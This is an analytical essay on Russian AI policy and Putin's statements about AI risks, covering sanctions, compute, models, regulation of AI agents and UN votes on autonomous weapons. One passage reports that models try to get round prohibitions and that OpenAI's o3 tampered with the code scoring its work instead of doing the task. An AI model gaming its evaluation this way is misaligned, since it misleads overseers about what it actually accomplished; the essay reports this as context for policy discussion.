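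Sanctions have not completely shut out Nvidia's products. Reuters writes that they halted imports of the American chips needed for training, but Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 of Dell's most advanced AI servers to Russia within a few months. If those held eight processors each, as that model normally does, the shipments contained more AI chips than all seven Russian machines on the TOP500. Russian companies keep information about their data centres confidential, so the country's real capacity is unknown, but it is probably well above the official baseline. Smuggled hardware is expensive, and buyers cannot count on spare parts or further shipments.

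China is the obvious alternative source of advanced chips. German Gref of Sber went there in May 2026 to discuss access to its best ones, but a person with knowledge of the talks told Reuters they were inconclusive. Chinese developers have too few good chips, so Beijing has little reason to share them.

Kazakhstan may be another source of computing power for Russia. In October 2026 Freedom Holding, a large Kazakh financial company, announced an order for up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. At eight chips per server, that cluster would do more AI calculations per second than Russia's seven listed supercomputers combined. According to AsiaOne, Putin has signed a decree that lets Russian companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree, after Ukrainian drones targeted data centres and supercomputers in Russia. A month after Freedom's announcement, President Tokayev told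 Putin that Sber and Yandex were welcome in Kazakhstan's market.

There is no sign that Sber or Yandex will get to use the Freedom cluster. Its owner, Timur Turlov, gave up his Russian citizenship in 2022 and cut his business links with Russia, and American export rules would also be an obstacle. Even so, the decree is hard to reconcile with Putin's argument about suppliers, because a Russian model that runs in another country on American chips depends on two foreign governments. Either government could press the button he warned about in the same month.

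### Models, money and international rank

Sber presented new versions of GigaChat and of its video model Kandinsky at the 2026 conference. Its claims about quality rest largely on Russian tests. In March 2025 it announced that GigaChat 2 Max had taken first place on MERA, a set of tasks in Russian. MERA comes from the industry association that Sber and other companies founded to help carry out the 2019 strategy. First place shows that GigaChat handles Russian well, which matters to its customers, but is weak evidence of how well it does harder work such as programming or mathematics.

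Russian companies' own choices are better evidence. T-Bank and Yandex built important models on Alibaba's Qwen, and they probably would not have done so, even to save money, if an equally good Russian model had been available.

Large Russian businesses could spend 357 billion roubles on AI in 2027, twice as much as before, according to Vesti. That is 42% of the 2030 target, and spending would then have to rise by about a third every year to reach it. The target covers organisations of every size, so the gap is somewhat smaller. This target looks like the most achievable of the serious ones, partly because money spent on foreign hardware at inflated prices counts towards it.

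Russia came 31st of 83 countries, behind India and Brazil, in the 2024 Global AI Index, which the British news company Tortoise Media compiles from measures of investment, innovation and implementation. A few places up or down mean little, because such rankings depend on how their makers weight the parts, but no reasonable weighting would move Russia to the "leading positions" named in Decree 490.

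### Why Russia is behind

The government's list of achievements is mostly about use. More than 100 million people, in a country of about 146 million, have accounts on Gosuslugi, the state's online services portal. According to a Vesti headline, Grigorenko has said that over half of Russians use Russian AI models, and Tokayev told the Moscow conference that Yandex was the biggest employer in Kazakhstan. These are real successes, and few European countries have search engines or online services of their own that can compete with Google's. However, Gosuslugi works mainly because the state joined up its databases and moved its forms online, which takes good administration more than advanced AI. Usage figures also don't show how good the models are, particularly where the best foreign ones are officially unavailable.

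Reuters puts sanctions first among its explanations, and for chips it is plainly right. But sanctions can't explain the whole gap, because it was already wide before the invasion. The fastest machine Yandex built in 2021 had 1,592 Nvidia processors. Microsoft had built one with 10,000 for OpenAI the year before, when Russian companies could still buy as many as they could afford.

Russia was short of private investment before the war, and the war made the shortage worse. Foreign venture capital left in 2022. The central bank's main interest rate was 21% from October 2024 to June 2025, and hardly anyone would borrow at that rate to build a data centre that might pay for itself in ten years. A few big companies and the state, which is also paying for the war, have had to provide nearly all the money.

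Emigration is harder to measure. The digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists had left that year, roughly a tenth of the total, and that most of them still worked for Russian companies. Who left matters more than how many, because a few hundred people with experience training large models can strongly affect a country's AI industry.

The breakup of Yandex illustrates the combined damage from the departures and the loss of foreign capital. In 2024 its Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to Russian investors and kept a small cloud-computing firm, Nebius, which employs many former Yandex engineers and can buy Nvidia's newest chips. In September 2025 Nebius signed a $17.4 billion contract to supply Microsoft with computing power for AI, worth about thirteen times what Akimov had expected Russia's entire federal project to cost.

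## What he says about the dangers of AI

Putin told schoolchildren in Yaroslavl in 2017 that AI brought threats that were hard to predict. He has since named many threats, among them cyberattacks, lost jobs, bad loans and foreign values in AI models. He wants the law to limit what AI agents may do on their own, but he opposes bans on the technology. Russia voted against UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

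### Why he opposes bans

According to Meduza, Putin said at AI Journey in November 2023 that the future does not lie with bans, because whatever Russia banned would develop elsewhere and Russia would fall behind. But he wanted people to use AI safely and rationally, with traditional culture as the ethical check on technology. He named Tolstoy, Dostoevsky, Chekhov and two Soviet science fiction writers as guides.

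Three weeks later, on 14 December 2023, a student at St Petersburg State University used an AI copy of Putin's face and voice to question him during his televised phone-in. The student asked whether he had many doubles and what he thought of the dangers of AI. Putin replied that only one person should look like him and speak with his voice, and that he would be that person. He answered the question about dangers much as he had at AI Journey, saying that nobody can prevent the development of AI, so Russia should be among the leaders.

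He repeated the point on 26 November 2026, when he warned against "excessive prohibitions" and attempts to block technologies. "It is obvious that it just cannot be done", he said, according to Sputnik.

The 2023 argument works well against a ban by one country, but not against a ban that all the main developers agree on, because none of them would then continue the work elsewhere. If anything, it is a reason to seek such an agreement.

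The 2026 version is harder to defend. Putin's government has blocked Facebook and Instagram since March 2022 and the messaging app Signal since August 2024. It evidently thinks these blocks are worth having even though many Russians get round them. Advanced AI should also be easier to restrict than a messaging app, since training it takes huge data centres full of chips that very few companies can make. American export controls on those chips have already slowed Russia down.

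### Strong AI and the comparison with nuclear weapons

Putin said the most about international limits on AI in his interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson, recorded in Moscow on 6 February 2024. Carlson asked him when the "AI empire" would start. Putin talked about genetically engineered soldiers and Elon Musk's brain implants, and said there was no stopping Musk, so people should persuade him to accept some rules. He said it was impossible to stop research on AI or genetics, just as it had once been impossible to stop the use of gunpowder. But he also said that the nuclear powers had begun to negotiate once they felt that their weapons threatened human existence, and he expected countries to reach an agreement on AI when they recognised a similar threat from its "unbridled and uncontrolled" development.

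In December 2024, Putin told the AI Journey conference that Russia had a "direct duty" to take part as an equal in the worldwide race for strong AI. According to the Kremlin transcript, he defined strong AI as technologies that will surpass humans in key activities, and said a growing number of experts expected it in the foreseeable future. He said it would speed up science, for example by shortening the path from hypothesis to discovery by tens or hundreds of times, but he mentioned no danger specific to it.

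If the nuclear comparison holds, a government can race to build AI and still expect to limit it later. The first treaty to restrict nuclear tests came in 1963, fourteen years after the first Soviet test and a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then allowed the five countries that had already tested a bomb to keep their weapons and barred others that joined from building one. A government that expects AI to go the same way has a strong reason to join the race before talks begin. Putin didn't say this, but Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior executive at Sber, came close in November 2025 when he told Reuters that countries with their own language models were forming a new "nuclear club".

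The problem with this plan is its timing. After Hiroshima, everybody could see what a nuclear weapon did, and countries still had decades to negotiate. If strong AI surpasses people in key activities, the first unmistakable sign of danger may come too late to agree on anything. An AI agreement would also be harder to check, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot show what a data centre is training.

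It is also a little odd that Putin doesn't ask for limits on AI now. Russia is well behind the United States and China, and a country that is behind usually gains when those ahead have to slow down. He may fear that a limit would keep Russia behind them permanently.

The only international step he proposed in the 2024 speech was a "foresight", a strategic session in Russia on the future of AI. It was meant to help countries respond to risks and find new areas for scientific breakthroughs and partnerships. The proposal was for discussion and included no limits on AI.

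### Could people lose control?

On 21 September 2017, three weeks after the lesson in Yaroslavl, Putin visited Yandex and asked its head, Arkady Volozh, half in jest, when AI would "eat us". Volozh said he hoped it never would, and pointed out that an excavator digs better than a man with a shovel but doesn't eat anybody. Putin answered that excavators don't think. Putin had the better argument, because people who worry about AI fear that it will pursue its own goals, which excavators don't do.

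He touched on the subject again in 2024, in a discussion about teachers. He said that people still set all the main tasks for AI, but that the distinction between their roles would inevitably blur, "possibly in the not-so-distant future". He didn't say what should happen then, and went on to talk about how teachers motivate their pupils.

According to Vesti, he said in November 2026 that neural networks were becoming smarter and more cunning and were even trying to get round certain prohibitions. He was right about that. In June 2025, for example, the American evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 had tampered with the code that scored its work instead of doing the task properly.

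Putin does not warn in any of these remarks that people could permanently lose control of advanced AI. He has spoken about AI so often that he may have done so elsewhere, but he does not regularly stress this danger. By contrast, Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, saw the approach of the apocalypse in the development of AI, according to an RBC headline on the day of Putin's 2026 speech.

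### Cyberattacks and AI agents

Putin spoke more urgently about cyberattacks. In the same 2026 speech, he said Russia was seeing a serious increase in AI-related incidents around the world, and called for effective protection of the state, critical infrastructure, citizens and businesses. According to RBC, he recalled "black October" the previous month, when cyberattacks using AI increased.

Maksut Shadayev, the digital minister, had used the same phrase at another conference earlier that day. According to Kommersant, he said that searching for vulnerabilities now took much less skill because AI agents found them as if on a production line. He concluded that the state would have to rebuild its information systems to contain attacks or, failing that, recover very quickly. This is sensible whether or not AI caused the rise in October, because Russia has reason to expect more attacks even without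 better AI. Pro-Ukrainian hackers have attacked Russian organisations throughout the war, and in July 2025 they forced the airline Aeroflot to cancel dozens of flights.

Putin's most specific proposals concern AI agents. He said they were already signing contracts and making payments, and so were forming an "agent economy". He wanted the law to define which steps they may not take without human control and participation. He also wanted liability insurance for AI errors, covering both the developer and the service that uses the system, according to Kommersant.

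Russia already requires some companies to insure against harm caused by AI. Since January 2025, the requirement has applied to those testing AI under special experimental rules. Extending it to ordinary business could help, because insurers have to estimate how often a system fails and will charge more for a less reliable one. But insurers need a record of past losses to set a price, and AI agents have hardly been in use long enough to provide one.

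The list of forbidden steps will matter more, but in the accounts by Kommersant, Vesti and Luan, Putin gave no examples of what it should include. Requiring a person to approve every payment would make agents nearly useless to a shop, but restricting only very large transfers would leave most of the risk in place. A legal limit also binds the company and doesn't directly affect the model. If models try to get round prohibitions, as Putin said they do, someone has to build technical barriers and test whether they work.

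Putin asked digital platforms, banks, business associations and the Russian AI Alliance to agree on the rules among themselves and propose them to the government. These organisations know the technology, but they also have the most to lose from strict rules. Sber is particularly well placed to influence the proposals because it is a bank, develops AI and helped found the Alliance. The Alliance's main safety commitment so far has been a voluntary code of ethics. German Gref told Putin in 2024 that all of the Alliance's more than 800 member companies had signed the code, so it probably doesn't forbid much that they want to do.

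### Jobs, thinking and money

Putin's view of which jobs are at risk has changed. In 2023 he said that AI could not replace doctors or teachers but might replace their assistants. In his November 2026 speech he said that AI agents threatened the jobs of junior and even middle-level staff.

In the same speech he presented AI as a way to overcome Russia's shortage of people and workers, according to Open Systems, a Russian publisher of computing magazines. The two remarks are compatible, because Russian unemployment was only a little over 2% in 2025 and employers who cannot find staff will welcome a machine that does the work. The danger is greater for people starting a career. Junior staff become senior staff by doing junior work, and if agents take over that work, Russia may later run short of the senior staff Putin wants to put in charge of the agents.

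He also worries about what AI does to people's minds. At the start of October 2026 he said that "digital totalitarianism" in the development of AI was anti-human, gloomy and a dead end, according to the news channel Moscow 24. A few days later he called on society not to let AI divide people by intellect, and in November he said that working with AI must not make human intelligence fade, according to Vesti headlines. The first warning fits poorly with his praise for the police use of AI. In 2024 he told AI Journey that AI had cut robberies in Moscow by a factor of 10.5 and burglaries by a factor of almost 35. He didn't say over what period, or how anyone had separated the effect of AI from everything else that reduces burglary. Moscow's face recognition cameras, which presumably account for some of the effect he meant, have also helped the police detain protesters and men avoiding the draft.

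Profile, a business magazine, reports that Putin also warned in November 2026 about "shadow" use of AI at work. The term usually means that employees use chatbots without their employer's approval, often pasting in documents that end up on someone else's servers. The problem is probably more common in Russia than it would otherwise be, because Russians who use the leading American models for work rarely have permission. Banning the practice would do little unless the approved Russian tools were good enough for the job.

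Putin's financial warning applied to the whole AI industry. He told a conference run by Sber, Russia's largest bank, that the long-term commercial success of AI applications is "most likely not guaranteed", and that this creates a risk for the banks that lend to the projects. For now the risk is much bigger in the United States, where companies are borrowing far more to build data centres. But if state-controlled banks such as Sber finance the data centres Putin wants in Russia, the state will bear much of any loss.

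### The alliances and the UN initiative

Putin has put more effort into international cooperation on AI than into limits on it. At AI Journey on 11 December 2024, he watched the launch of an International Alliance on Artificial Intelligence and said, "The more alliances we forge, the brighter the future that awaits us all." Gref said that associations from 15 countries, including BRICS members, had agreed to sign its memorandum and that 13 representatives were ready to do so that day. The alliance was meant to address the risks of AI, among which Gref mentioned fake content and criminals who use AI to steal money through messaging apps. Its members are national AI associations, so the memorandum doesn't bind any government. The American companies that build many of the most advanced models were not part of the alliance.

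On 28 May 2026 Putin announced an international AI alliance that would bring together leading business and scientific minds from several countries, according to *Putin announces international AI alliance* (2026). It is unclear whether he meant a new body or an expansion of the one from 2024. The leaders of the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc that Russia dominates, were meeting in Astana that day for a forum with the theme "The EAEU in the Global Digital Race: Betting on Artificial Intelligence". kt.kz's *Tokayev urges AI push across EAEU* (2026) reports that the Kazakh president called there for wider use of AI. Both the theme and his call were about catching up, and safety was a minor matter at best.

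A day before Putin's November 2026 speech, Sputnik described a Russian initiative at the UN in a headline as a challenge to the "Western grip on AI". The wording suggests concern about who controls the technology, which has been Putin's main complaint since 2023.

### Military AI and the votes on autonomous weapons

In Sputnik's English version, Putin said in November 2026 that AI could become an even more powerful weapon in human hands, including in the military sphere. RT на русском reports that he used the word *orudie*, which can mean a tool as well as a weapon, so he may have sounded less alarmed in Russian. He also said nobody must ever be allowed to use new technologies against Russia's interests. He was worried about AI in the hands of Russia's enemies, and two years earlier he had listed stronger defence among Russia's reasons for needing AI.

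Russia's UN votes are a better guide to what limits he would accept. In December 2023 the General Assembly passed its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect countries' views and write a report. It passed by 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, and Russia voted against it. In December 2024 a second resolution, which set up informal consultations in New York, passed by 166 to 3, with only Belarus and North Korea joining Russia in opposition. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a third by 156 to 5, and the United States joined Russia in voting against it.

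In December 2024, Russia also voted against a broader resolution on military AI, which said that international law applies to such systems and asked for another report. North Korea cast the only other vote against the resolution.

Russian diplomats have given two main reasons for their position on autonomous weapons. They say that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons, so no new treaty is needed, and that a second set of talks in New York would undermine the expert group that has discussed the subject in Geneva since 2017. The second reason has some merit, because a treaty that the main military powers don't join would achieve little, and those powers take part in Geneva. But the Geneva group decides by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a result there, while in the General Assembly Russia can be outvoted.

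Russia has argued in Geneva that human control of weapons matters, but that each state should choose its form and that direct control by an operator isn't the only option. Putin now wants Russian law to list the steps an AI agent may not take without a person, even when the agent is only making a payment. His government has resisted a comparable international list for weapons.

This doesn't quite contradict what he told Carlson, that countries would negotiate once they felt threatened. Most governments have voted as if they already feel threatened. Russia has an obvious reason to wait to negotiate, since it is fighting a war in which both sides are making their drones more autonomous. They are doing so partly because a drone that can find its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link.
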